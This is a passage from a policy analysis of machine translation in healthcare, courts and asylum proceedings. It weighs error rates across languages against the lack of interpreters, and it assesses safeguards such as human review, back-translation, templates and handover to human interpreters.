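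Courts should also get visitors' informed consent for in-person use, explain how the software will use their data, and have a complaints procedure. To judge a complaint, a court needs a record of what the person said and how the software translated it. Courts cannot expect staff to notice every error. At one court's pilot, the software kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. This confused visitors, but the staff could not see what was wrong because they did not speak the language.

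The guide is advice, and it probably understates how much courts were already using machine translation. It cites a survey in which only one of 11 responding states used it, and only for English captions. California courts were using their translation app at the time, so the survey seems to have missed at least one state. The guide also relies on Justice Department guidance that strongly discouraged machine translation, even with a disclaimer. The department withdrew or suspended its guidance on language access later that year.

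A state can also set limits through its contracts. Interpreting companies that work under a Commonwealth of Massachusetts contract may not use AI or machine translation during a session, even to take notes. The restriction does not apply to the hospitals they serve.

### The European Union and England

In the European Union, Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects in criminal cases a right to free interpreting in police interviews and court hearings, and to written translations of essential documents such as the charges. Both must be good enough for suspects to understand the case against them and defend themselves. The directive does not mention machine translation, but its wording implies that interpreters are people. For example, it allows them to work by video or telephone unless a fair hearing requires them to be physically present.

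In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to the case of a Swedish man whom Hungarian police had questioned through an interpreter of unknown competence. It held that a court may not try someone in their absence if poor interpreting kept them from learning of the accusation in a language they understood, or if nobody can establish how good the interpreting was. A police force that used an app and kept no record of the conversation would also have difficulty showing how good the translation was.

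The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems, including some that help judges apply the law or help officials examine asylum claims. But it exempts many systems that do only preparatory work, such as translating initial documents, an example given in its introductory text. An asylum office could therefore argue that software that translates an applicant's statement is not high-risk, even though mistranslating "I" as "we" might decide the case. The high-risk category also includes systems for emergency patient triage, so a hospital chatbot that sorts emergencies could face stricter requirements than a translation app.

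England's health service relies more on guidance. NHS England's 2018 guidance for primary care, which includes family doctors, recommends always offering patients a registered interpreter and strongly discourages relying on relatives. It advises practices to avoid tools such as Google Translate because nobody can assure the quality of their translations. American hospitals, by contrast, may use a machine translation once a qualified translator has reviewed it.

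A practice that ignores the NHS guidance does not automatically break the law, but the patient may have a claim under the Equality Act 2010. The act covers nationality and ethnic or national origins, though it does not list language as a protected characteristic. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a policy puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification, even if nobody intended it. A Somali patient in London who received a dangerous machine translation could therefore bring a claim of indirect discrimination, while private individuals in the United States cannot bring this kind of claim under Title VI.

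## When is machine translation better than the help people would otherwise get?

The rules for hospitals and courts assume that a qualified interpreter or translator is available. Often none is, and the patient or client has to rely on a handout in English or a relative's summary, or wait several days. Whether machine translation improves on that depends on how well it handles the language and whether the institution uses it to fill gaps or to spend less on interpreters.

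### How often people get nothing in their own language

Researchers often cite a finding that only 8% of patients who prefer a language other than English receive discharge instructions in that language. The figure comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examined 200 records from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. All 100 English speakers got instructions in English, while eight of the 100 patients who preferred another language got instructions in it.

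The 8% comes from a sample in which Austad and colleagues chose 20 records each for Spanish, Haitian Creole, Cape Verdean Creole, Vietnamese and a mixed group of other languages, so it is not the hospital's overall rate. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers got instructions in their language, but no one did in the mixed group, which included speakers of Somali and Tigrinya. If 70% of the hospital's patients in these language groups spoke Spanish, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 15%. Wu and colleagues cite the 8% in an article about emergency departments, although these patients had been admitted to general medical wards.

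Other hospitals do better. *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025) covers 175 discharges observed at two New York emergency departments, 73 of them involving patients who preferred a language other than English. About half of those patients got discharge papers in their language. The exact share is unclear because the paper gives 55% in one place as the share who got them and in another as the share who didn't. Spoken help was much more common, with staff holding 88% of discharge conversations in the patient's language.

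Spoken help is often missing too. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* and found that staff used professional interpreters in 29% of visits where one was needed. The figure was 49% for children and 16% for adults. The rate varied very widely between hospitals and showed no clear trend over time.

An ordered translation may come too late for a patient who is about to leave, or for a parent who has to give a medicine that night. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get one in 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more commonly takes several days. At the 10 to 30 cents a word that Haynes reports for California, translating the median Seattle instruction of 243 words would also cost about $24 to $73.

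Courts are also short of interpreters. In *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, Austin (2026) reports that fewer than 30 full-time interpreters work in the courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago, and attributes the shortage partly to low pay and stress. San Francisco court interpreters also complained of low pay, as well as weak remote interpreting, when they planned a walkout in October (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over 'unfair labor practices'*).

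Many people already use translation software to fill these gaps. *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* (2026) reports that 82.8% of surveyed health workers in Germany and Romania had used Google Translate, though the figure doesn't measure how often. *Delivery of interpreting services in UK primary care by population needs* (2026) describes staff using it when they could not reach a telephone interpreter, or when a parent arrived unexpectedly with a sick child.

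Patients use machine translation too. One Spanish-speaking parent told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues that she photographs her daughter's medicine instructions and has Google translate them. If a hospital refuses to use machine translation, patients may therefore just use it on their own phones, where no one on the staff will see the result.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows when a machine translation should do less harm than an English sheet. Let N be the expected harm to a patient who gets only the English, and E the harm from a translation with at least one clinically impactful error. If a translation has a probability p of containing such an error, and an error-free translation does no harm, the machine translation is better when

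N > p × E

Dividing by E gives N ÷ E > p. For machine translation to be better, the harm from having no translation, divided by the harm from a flawed one, has to be larger than the chance of a flawed one.

Suppose a flawed translation does 100 units of harm on average and an English sheet does 50. In Spanish, Azure's translations had an impactful error in 23.5% of documents, so the expected harm is 23.5 units and the translation is better. In Somali, the rate was 97.1%, so the expected harm is 97.1 units and the English sheet is better.

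The table gives the ratio each kind of translation has to beat, using the document-level rates from Martos and colleagues.

| Language | Ratio needed for Azure | Ratio needed for a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Vietnamese | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Somali | 0.97 | 0.32 |

Nobody has measured the true ratio, but the professional error rates in the last column suggest a minimum for Chinese. Most people would rather give a Chinese-speaking family a professional translation than an English sheet. If they are right, the ratio for Chinese must be above 0.59, the share of professionally translated Chinese documents that contained an impactful error. If the ratio were that high for Spanish, Azure's Spanish translations would be clearly better than English sheets. Its Vietnamese and Chinese translations would still be in doubt, and its Somali ones would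 help only if a flawed translation were hardly worse than none.

These ratios apply to one system tested on documents from 2023 and 2024. A better model would have a lower p and pass the test more easily. But passing doesn't make an unreviewed translation lawful, because the US health rule requires a qualified translator to check discharge instructions.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats all flawed documents as equally harmful. Azure's flawed Somali documents had about four bad sections each, while the professionals' had fewer than two. E is therefore probably higher for Azure's Somali translations, which makes the comparison with professionals too favorable to Azure.

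The correct parts of a flawed document also help. In Spanish, 138 of the 148 sections Azure translated had no impactful error, so a family with a flawed sheet could still learn most of what it needed. If one bad line in an otherwise useful sheet does less harm than having no translation, machine translation is better even if every document contains an error. This argument is weak for Somali, where only 12 of the 148 sections had no impactful error.

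Some errors leave the reader no worse off than an English sheet would. In one asthma plan from the Seattle study, the translation kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction to take rescue medicine. The graders gave this omission the worst severity score, but a parent who couldn't read the English would have missed the instruction anyway. An invented instruction, however, can lead a parent to do something harmful that they would not otherwise have done.

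Even an omission can be worse than no translation if the reader trusts the text. A parent who can't read an English sheet knows it and may ask a nurse or call a cousin, but a parent given the sheet in Somali may see no reason to ask. Suppose the ratio would be 0.4 if nobody sought help, but half of the parents with an English sheet find someone who explains it correctly. The ratio then falls to 0.2, and even Azure's Spanish translations fail the test.

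The result also depends on what other help the patient has with the English sheet. When no written translation is available, Taira and colleagues recommend that the clinician write the instructions in English and have a certified interpreter explain them aloud. Most US hospitals can reach interpreters by telephone. The patient still can't reread the explanation at home, but N is much smaller than if they left with only the English sheet. If the patient would otherwise photograph the sheet and use Google Translate, N includes the harm from Google's errors, and a better system chosen by the hospital could easily be an improvement.

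Someone also has to judge how bad each outcome is. Martos and colleagues warn hospitals against assuming they know how families weigh speed against quality. One parent may want a rough translation tonight, while another may prefer to wait for one they can trust.

For courts, even p is unknown, because no study described here has counted serious errors in machine-translated court notices. The harms also differ. Someone who receives an English notice may realise it is important and take it to a legal-aid office. If a translation gives the wrong hearing date, they may see no need for help and lose the case by default.

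### Does software replace interpreters?

The break-even test assumes that the software serves people who would otherwise get nothing. Critics fear that once a cheap tool exists, institutions will also use it for people who would otherwise have had an interpreter. One nurse practitioner told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues that hospitals might reduce interpreter services or the number of interpreters.

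According to Li and colleagues, of every 100 emergency patients who need an interpreter, 29 get a professional and 71 do not. If a hospital gave all 100 an app instead, the 71 might gain and the 29 would probably lose. The change would do harm overall if the average loss among the 29 was more than about 2.4 times the average gain among the 71 (71 ÷ 29). About half of children already get a professional, so for them the change would do harm overall if the average loss was even slightly larger than the average gain. In a language that the app handles badly, the 71 might not gain anything.

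Machine translation seems to have reduced demand for human translators in the wider economy. The economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment was lower where more people used Google Translate, and a statistical method designed to separate cause from coincidence supported the result. According to a summary published by Convoco, there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been.

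These are jobs that were never created rather than layoffs, and the study covers translation for all kinds of employers. A company that stops paying translators for marketing emails, for example, does not put patients at risk. The rules on interpreters may also have protected jobs in hospitals. So the study makes substitution in health care and the courts plausible but does not show that it has happened there.

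A review of 32 studies by Li and colleagues found no clear rise or fall in the use of professional interpreters in emergency departments between 1997 and 2025, so there is no sign that translation apps have replaced them. But only five of the studies date from the 2020s, so the review could easily have missed a recent fall.

Haynes reports that AI is changing interpreters' work in California rather than replacing them. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, but now they correct an AI draft in 5 to 10 minutes. The software's vendor says that in its own evaluation, interpreters rated more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries medically acceptable.

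A hospital can use the time saved to translate more documents or to employ fewer people. If it translates 8% of its discharge sheets, its staff would have to produce 12.5 times as many to reach every patient. The speed-up reported in Los Angeles, at least 12-fold, would make that just about possible without hiring anyone. But in the controlled test by Brewster and colleagues, correcting a draft was only about 2.4 times as fast as translating from scratch. That would raise coverage from 8% to about 19%, and the hospital would still have enough untranslated sheets to keep all its translators busy.

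Some institutions are open about wanting to save money. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, and Murphy (2026) reports in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that it is considering AI to reduce the bill. Vendors told Haynes that AI-assisted work can cut costs by 50% to 70%, which would have to come mostly from paying for less human time.

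AI can also make human interpreting worse without replacing anyone. For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed staff at LanguageLine, a large telephone interpreting company that introduced AI scheduling software in 2025. One Spanish interpreter said she now gets as little as 15 seconds between calls at busy times, down from a few minutes. A Russian interpreter said exhaustion leads to mistakes by the end of the day. A union is trying to organise these workers. Nobody has measured their error rates before and after the change.

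### Who bears the errors

The need is often greatest in the languages that software translates worst. In the New England study, Spanish speakers were the most likely to get instructions in their own language, and Spanish was also the language Azure translated best. A hospital that used machine translation for everyone would help its Spanish speakers most and give its Somali speakers the most dangerous documents. Somali speakers may also have more trouble finding a bilingual staff member to check a sentence or take a complaint.

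Austad and colleagues recorded whether the instructions were in the patient's language. That is a sensible measure when the usual problem is an English sheet, which an auditor can see in a Somali speaker's file. If the hospital translated everything with Azure, the same audit would show a rise from 8% to 100%, but it would not show that almost every Somali document contained an impactful error.

### Supervised use or suspension

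Hospital researchers mostly argue for using machine translation under supervision. Lopez and colleagues propose that the software draft each translation as soon as staff request it and that a translator correct the draft. Hospitals would begin with documents and languages that have tested well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries. Translators would keep the final say, which Lopez and colleagues also offer as an answer to fears about jobs. But they also want the law to specify when a hospital may use a machine translation without review, so their proposal could reduce human work later.

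Legal-aid groups object to comparing machine translation with no help at all. The 35 organisations that asked California in August to suspend automated translation point out that the state's courts adopted a language access plan in 2015. Many of the plan's commitments were still unmet in 2020, when courts began using machine translation instead, according to a press release from California Rural Legal Assistance and its partners. If a court has a duty to provide an interpreter, its failure to provide one is a poor standard for judging an app. A court that had carried out its plan would have to show that the app was as good as an interpreter.

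This is a strong reply to a court deciding how to spend next year's budget. It helps less with the visitor at the counter today, because suspending the app does not provide an interpreter. The organisations therefore also want the courts to carry out the rest of the 2015 plan.

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by a practising interpreter, responds to people who call the dangers hypothetical. In one of its cases, a man was arrested because software translated a harmless greeting as a threat. Such cases prove that serious harm happens, but they can't show whether software does more harm than it prevents, since a collection of AI errors leaves out people who were harmed by having no translation.

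The 35 groups and Lopez and colleagues are closer than the word "suspension" suggests. Chang (2026), in *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns*, describes the groups as opposing AI translations without qualified human review, and Lopez and colleagues also require that review for now. They disagree more about what to do where there are too few qualified reviewers.

Neither position offers much immediate help to a Somali or Khmu speaker. Lopez and colleagues would leave languages that test badly to human translators, and a suspension would have the same effect. Martos and colleagues want developers to improve the software, and object both to accepting worse translations in these languages and to leaving the languages out. In the meantime, if the hospital can find a telephone interpreter, the interpreter can translate the English sheet aloud. Staff at Contra Costa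 Health in California told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients speak languages that even LanguageLine could not cover.

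## Which safeguards are justified, and for which uses?

A hospital or court can check machine translations, restrict what the software may translate, or have a person take over. The strongest check is to have a qualified translator compare the whole text with the original. But translators also miss errors, and comparing a long document may take more time than the institution has.

### Human review

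Correcting a machine draft is usually faster than translating from scratch, as both the Los Angeles hospital and Brewster and colleagues found. Briva-Iglesias (2026) reviews the written evidence in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* and concludes that it favours corrected drafts over both raw machine output and fully manual translation.

The main weakness of human review is that the reviewer can miss errors. Lopez and colleagues warn that translators may come to rely on the machine-translated draft and stop evaluating it. They suggest that the software occasionally ask a translator to justify leaving a sentence unchanged. They also warn that fixing a poor draft can take more effort than translating from scratch.

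None of the studies described here counted how many dangerous errors reviewers miss, but the Seattle figures show why that number matters. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the bad sections in Azure's drafts. Most flawed Spanish documents had only one bad section, so the share of Spanish documents with a clinically impactful error would fall from 23.5% to about 6%. Flawed Somali documents had about four each, and the chance of catching all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. About 57% of the Somali documents would still contain an error, compared with 32% of those that professionals translated from scratch. The reviewer would have to catch about 90% of the bad sections to match the professionals.

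A hospital could measure its own rate by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a bad translation. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Heidelberg checked German scan reports that DeepL had translated into English. They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but some contained serious errors. One translated a German term for increased hardening of tissue as "multiple sclerosis".

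All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports. For 18 of the translations, at least one radiologist rated them poor or unusable, but for ten of those 18, only one did.

Seibold and colleagues found that reviewers agreed much more closely in their corrections than in their ratings. Some of that agreement was inevitable because they were all correcting the same draft and left most of it unchanged. Corrections are still more informative than a score out of five because they show exactly what the reviewer thought was wrong. Haynes reports that translators in Los Angeles also label each edit as a matter of style, clarity or critical meaning, so the hospital can count dangerous errors separately.

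### Orange County's courts

The Superior Court of Orange County, California, uses a language model to translate from English into Spanish and Vietnamese. Sanchez and Howard, who run the court's operations and technology, describe the project in *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (2025). The court started with brochures and video scripts, then moved on to dependency reports, which help a judge decide whether to take a child from parents accused of abuse or neglect. These reports can exceed 75 pages, and interpreters used to spend hours reading them aloud in the parent's language.

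A certified Spanish translator, who didn't know which system had produced which translation, gave the language model an average score of 3.75 out of 5 and Azure's translation software 2.80. The scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so these scores measure fluency, not accuracy. Another language model compared 400 items with official translations, using criteria that included accuracy, and scored the first model 3.85 and Azure 3.58. For Vietnamese, Sanchez and Howard report only how closely Azure's wording matched a reference translation.

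The court planned to try the software on one type of dependency report, in one courtroom, in mid-September 2025. A shortage of interpreters had made the software attractive, and what Sanchez and Howard call an "interpreter crisis" led the court to introduce it on 21 August, before the planned trial, in all its dependency courtrooms and for all reports.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) presents Orange County's translation project as an example for other courts. According to NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation*, the county hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control, tracked errors and put disclaimers on the translations. The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* says that combining software with certified review improved accuracy, lowered costs and sped up cases, but neither publication gives figures.

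None of the three accounts makes clear whether a translator checks every dependency report before a parent receives it. Brewster and colleagues' translators took 7.1 minutes to correct a draft of about 75 words. At that speed, a 75-page report with 300 words a page would take about 35 hours. A long, repetitive report would probably go faster, but a full check could still take longer than reading it aloud did. Checking only samples would save the court a great deal of time, but most parents would receive text that nobody has reviewed.

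In the California dispute, the 35 groups that Chang describes could accept Orange County's system if a qualified translator checks every report, but not if translators only check samples.

### Back-translation and quality estimation

Back-translation is cheap and lets someone who reads only English check a translation by comparing two English texts. But it can mislead, as the Kansas trooper's question about searching a car shows.

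| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English original | "Can I search the car?" |
| Google's Spanish | "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" (Can I look for the car?) |
| Possible back-translation | "Can I search the car?" |

*Buscar* can mean "search for", so software could easily turn it back into "search". The two English sentences would then match even though the Spanish is wrong. They can also differ when the Spanish is right, if the mistake occurs in the translation back into English.

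Quality estimation predicts a score from the original and the translation, without translating it back. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared quality estimation with back-translation by testing 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. Each doctor saw 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either back-translations or quality labels. The researchers had chosen sentences likely to cause errors, and bilingual doctors had judged how dangerous each translation was.

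| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| A drained knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better than the software's quality labels at exposing dangerous errors, although most doctors in both groups got the painkiller sentence wrong. The labels were often misleading. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk, but the software gave only two of these its lowest label. It labelled five as keeping most of the meaning and two as fully consistent with the original.

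But quality estimation did better on a measure that combined correct decisions with confidence. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels and only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, mainly because the labels helped doctors approve good translations. Doctors also had more confidence in quality estimation for clinical work (2.6 out of 5, against 1.6), even though it let more dangerous errors through. Back-translation was the better safeguard for discharge instructions, because a missed error can injure someone, while a needless check only takes time.

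Both the translation software and the quality model are now several generations old. The doctors were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

### Questions and answers

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four kinds of help on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each participant judged whether 20 translations of Covid guidance were safe to share with a neighbour, before and after seeing one kind of help. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first row is calculated from the published averages.

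| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | about 62% |
| Possible errors highlighted in the Spanish | 65% |
| A language model's comments on the quality | 69% |
| Back-translation | 72% |
| Table of questions and answers | 77% |

The table of questions comes from *AskQE* (2025). A language model writes questions about the English text, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the discharge sheet that loses its warning about alcohol, one question might be "What should the patient avoid?" The original gives "alcohol" and the back-translation gives no answer, which reveals the omission. *AskQE* reports that the method led to better decisions about accepting translations than other quality estimates did. But because it relies on a back-translation, it would miss the trooper's mistake too.

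The difference between question tables and back-translation could be due to chance. Even with the tables, people made the wrong decision nearly a quarter of the time, and they were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. People changed 13% of decisions from right to wrong after reading the language model's comments, compared with 7% to 8% after seeing back-translations or question tables.

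These errors were planted in otherwise good Spanish translations, which probably made them easier to spot than errors in a poor Somali translation. Neither experiment tested a low-resource language, for which the back-translation is itself likely to be unreliable. The methods also help only the sender. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation into English would not help a neighbour who reads only Spanish.

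### Automated scoring

Hospitals may also use automated scores to decide whether a system is good enough to buy. Older scores count the words a system's translation shares with a professional one. In this invented example, English stands in for Spanish, and the professional version is "Take one tablet twice daily with food."

| Machine version | Professional's words it contains | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
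| "Take one tablet daily with food." | 6 of 7 | No, it halves the dose |
| "Have one pill two times a day at meals." | 1 of 7 | Yes |

Newer scores compare meaning by converting sentences into numbers, but "daily" and "twice daily" can still come out close together.

*Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert 2026) describes a University of Colorado study of Spanish discharge instructions written by language models. The team compared four automated scores with structured human review. The scores frequently failed to catch wrong medication instructions, the omission of warnings about when to return to hospital, and mistakes about negation or urgency. Lammert gives no error rates, so the report doesn't show how often the scores missed these errors. The team recommends using automated scores to choose between models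 and having people review the high-risk content.

Seibold and colleagues tested whether software could identify which translated reports needed review. When one radiologist's poor rating was enough to mean a translation needed review, no method did significantly better than chance, with ranking scores from 0.51 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. When at least two radiologists had to rate a translation poor, two language models scored 0.79 and 0.77. But only eight reports met that standard, so the true figures could be much lower. German and English also have far more data than most language pairs a hospital needs.

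The same team trained a program to predict which phrases radiologists would correct. It scored 0.73 for phrases that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed. Such a program could direct a tired reviewer to the riskiest lines, provided the reviewer still reads the others.

### Approved text, plain English and glossaries

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by translating common text once and reusing it. The Judicial Council of California (2026) plans to do this for courts, with standard translations that local courts can adapt at little or no cost. It sets minimum qualifications for translators and makes a committee responsible for updating existing translations.

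Professionally translating a typical Seattle discharge sheet costs $24 to $73, so translating a template that 500 families use would cost 5 to 15 cents per family. Most of the Seattle documents came from templates, so much of their text could have been translated in advance. But an error in a template would reach all 500 families, so a second translator should check it. Templates can't cover what a doctor writes for one patient.

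Plain English helps with that text. The epilepsy sentence in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment recommended a one-week "clonazepam bridge" for "breakthrough seizures". The Chinese translation rendered the seizures as "seizure of seizure" and attached "bridge" to the drug's name. "Take clonazepam for one week" would have been easier to translate correctly and easier for an English-speaking patient to understand.

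Lopez and colleagues suggest having a language model simplify the doctor's notes before translating them. The model could drop a warning while simplifying, and the translation would still match the simplified English. The doctor should therefore approve the simplified version, which is a quick check because it is still in English.

A glossary sets the translation the software uses for a term such as "no contest". It works less well for words with several meanings, such as "discharge", which can mean leaving hospital or fluid from a wound. Sample translations don't guarantee improvement, as the Seattle hospital found when it supplied its own leaflets to Azure.

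### Testing before release

Lopez and colleagues recommend testing a system on old documents, then in a small live trial in one language or with one type of document, and repeating both after any significant change to the model. Hospitals can't always tell when a model has changed. DeepL, for example, does not give users a fixed model version, so Seibold and colleagues could report only the date on which they ran it. A hospital using such a system could rerun the same test documents every month or require the vendor to announce changes.

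The number of documents the hospital needs to test depends on how low an error rate it wants to establish. By the calculation that Yao and colleagues used for thresholds, if a random sample of 59 documents contains no dangerous errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such documents contain one. To show that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would need a sample of 299 with no dangerous errors. Each language would need its own sample, which is expensive for a language that few patients speak. The hospital might do better to spend that money on translating the documents.

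The test must also match how people will use the system. Testing with clean transcripts would not have revealed that California's counter app could replace "DUI" with "IUD".

### Thresholds and handover

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language takes several hundred checked answers. In tests in African languages, the models' confidence scores mostly did not separate correct answers from wrong ones well enough for a threshold to work.

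A hospital can also decide by subject which conversations to hand over to a person. Opalite Health, a company that sells AI interpreting, automatically sends medium-risk and high-risk content to a person, according to Haynes. "High-risk" covers complex or sensitive conversations, while routine reminders count as low-risk. This approach doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its translation, but the software has to detect when a routine conversation becomes serious. Staff and patients should therefore be able to call a human interpreter at any point.

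Handing over to a telephone interpreter is a safeguard only if someone answers. Haynes puts the price of telephone interpreting at about $2 to $5 a minute, so a ten-minute call costs $20 to $50. For some languages, no interpreter is available at any price.

### Disclosure, complaints and incident reports

Lopez and colleagues want hospitals to tell patients when a translation is machine-generated and to explain that a human makes the final check. NCSC recommends disclaimers and a way for court users to report errors. A disclaimer does not make the translation more accurate, and no study described here measured whether it changes what patients do. It is most useful when it gives the patient an alternative, such as a number to call for an interpreter, because a patient who can only accept the app or leave has not really consented to it.

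Complaints are a poor measure of safety because the people affected often can't see the error. The San Diego clerks Sleap describes noticed the old app's slow updates, but could not have spotted a mistranslation into a language they didn't read. An institution should therefore investigate complaints and have translators check a random sample of conversations or documents.

Both depend on good records. Lopez and colleagues propose logging every translation with the date, language, model, first draft, final version and any harmful errors. Logging takes few resources, but the logs contain private medical or legal information, so they need protection.

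### A Spanish appointment reminder

Machine-generated reminders are justified if a qualified translator approves the template and the software fills in only the clinic, date and time. The hospital should test unusual entries and spell out the month, since 03/04 is 3 April to some readers and 4 March to others. Replies should go to someone who reads Spanish.

The message in this case takes very few forms, so a translator can check nearly all of them beforehand. That is the deciding factor, more than good results for Spanish discharge instructions. The same method would work in Somali.

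Haynes's hypothetical framework lists reminders as suitable for AI alone, assuming a human has checked the template. It also lists non-urgent portal messages. Hospitals would welcome this because these messages take up a lot of staff time. Advocates would have good reason to object, because a patient may mention chest pain in a message about a repeat prescription, and nobody can approve the translation of that message in advance. Instructions for preparing for a procedure also need human review, which Haynes's framework requires.

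### Somali discharge instructions

Sending out machine-translated Somali hospital documents without review is not justified. Azure made a clinically impactful error in 97% of a Seattle hospital's Somali documents, and a 2024 language model also did badly. Back-translation would not make the documents safe, because it relies on software to translate the same poor Somali back into English.

The better approach is for the hospital to use professionally translated templates for standard advice and have a Somali translator write or fully correct the rest. If the family has to leave before the translation is ready, an interpreter can read the English text aloud in Somali and ask the parent to repeat the main points, and the hospital can send the written version later. The hospital should use machine drafts only if its own tests show that correcting them gives results as good as a new translation,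 since the quick Somali corrections in Brewster and colleagues' study did not meet that standard.

People who want the same outcome would still disagree here. A hospital manager might argue that newer models are better and that a family going home tonight cannot wait for a translator. The manager may be right about the models, but Martos and colleagues call for further development and validation before hospitals use AI in languages other than Spanish. Patient advocates could reply that the hospital should have hired more Somali translators. Repeating the Seattle test on a current model, and scoring professional translations alongside it, would settle the disagreement about accuracy but not whether the hospital should have hired more translators.

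### A Hausa health chatbot on a small local model

Letting a small model answer medical questions freely in Hausa is not justified, even though such a model is cheap, runs offline on a clinic's own computer and keeps patients' questions private. In Gabriel and colleagues' study, a quarter of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, and many others were useless. Neither a warning label nor a confidence threshold would fix this.

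A more limited use might be justified, in which Hausa-speaking health workers write and record answers to common questions and the model only chooses among them. It would first play back the question it had matched, such as "Are you asking whether you can stop your tuberculosis medicine?", and pass everything else to a nurse. The model could still choose the wrong answer, but it could not invent a treatment. Before release, the clinic would need to test it on questions in patients' own words, including emergencies and messages that mix Hausa with other languages.

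Developers might object that this gives up most of what a chatbot can do, and that some patients have no nurse to call. That objection is serious for a remote clinic, but a patient with no other source of advice is also the least able to recover from a bad answer. A large online model may well be safer, but the Hausa study includes only four answers from Gemini, so a clinic would need to test that model too.

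### A Dari asylum statement

A lawyer can reasonably use machine translation to get a rough idea of what a Dari document is about and how urgent it is. For the statement that goes to the authorities, machine translation is justified only as a draft, which a qualified translator then checks line by line against the original. An interpreter should also read the final English version back to the applicant in Dari before the applicant signs it.

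This is necessary because one letter can change who a statement is about. In written Dari, only one letter separates *raftam* ("I went") from *raftim* ("we went"), and speakers often leave out the pronoun. Missing that letter could produce the same kind of contradiction that reportedly led to the rejection of the Afghan woman's claim. If speech recognition misheard the applicant, the Dari text itself would be wrong, and a back-translation would not reveal the error. The lawyer should therefore keep the recording, the original text and every draft.

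No study described here measured how often software makes serious errors in Dari asylum statements. The decision therefore depends on how much harm an error could cause and how hard it would be to undo.

Respond Crisis Translation would probably want a human translator from the start. A legal-aid office with one Dari translator and 40 clients might prefer to have the translator correct machine drafts, and could defend that choice if it measured which errors the translator missed. Neither arrangement helps an applicant in detention with only a tablet. That applicant should at least submit the Dari statement with the machine translation and say that software produced the English, so that an official who finds a contradiction can check the original before deciding the applicant lied.
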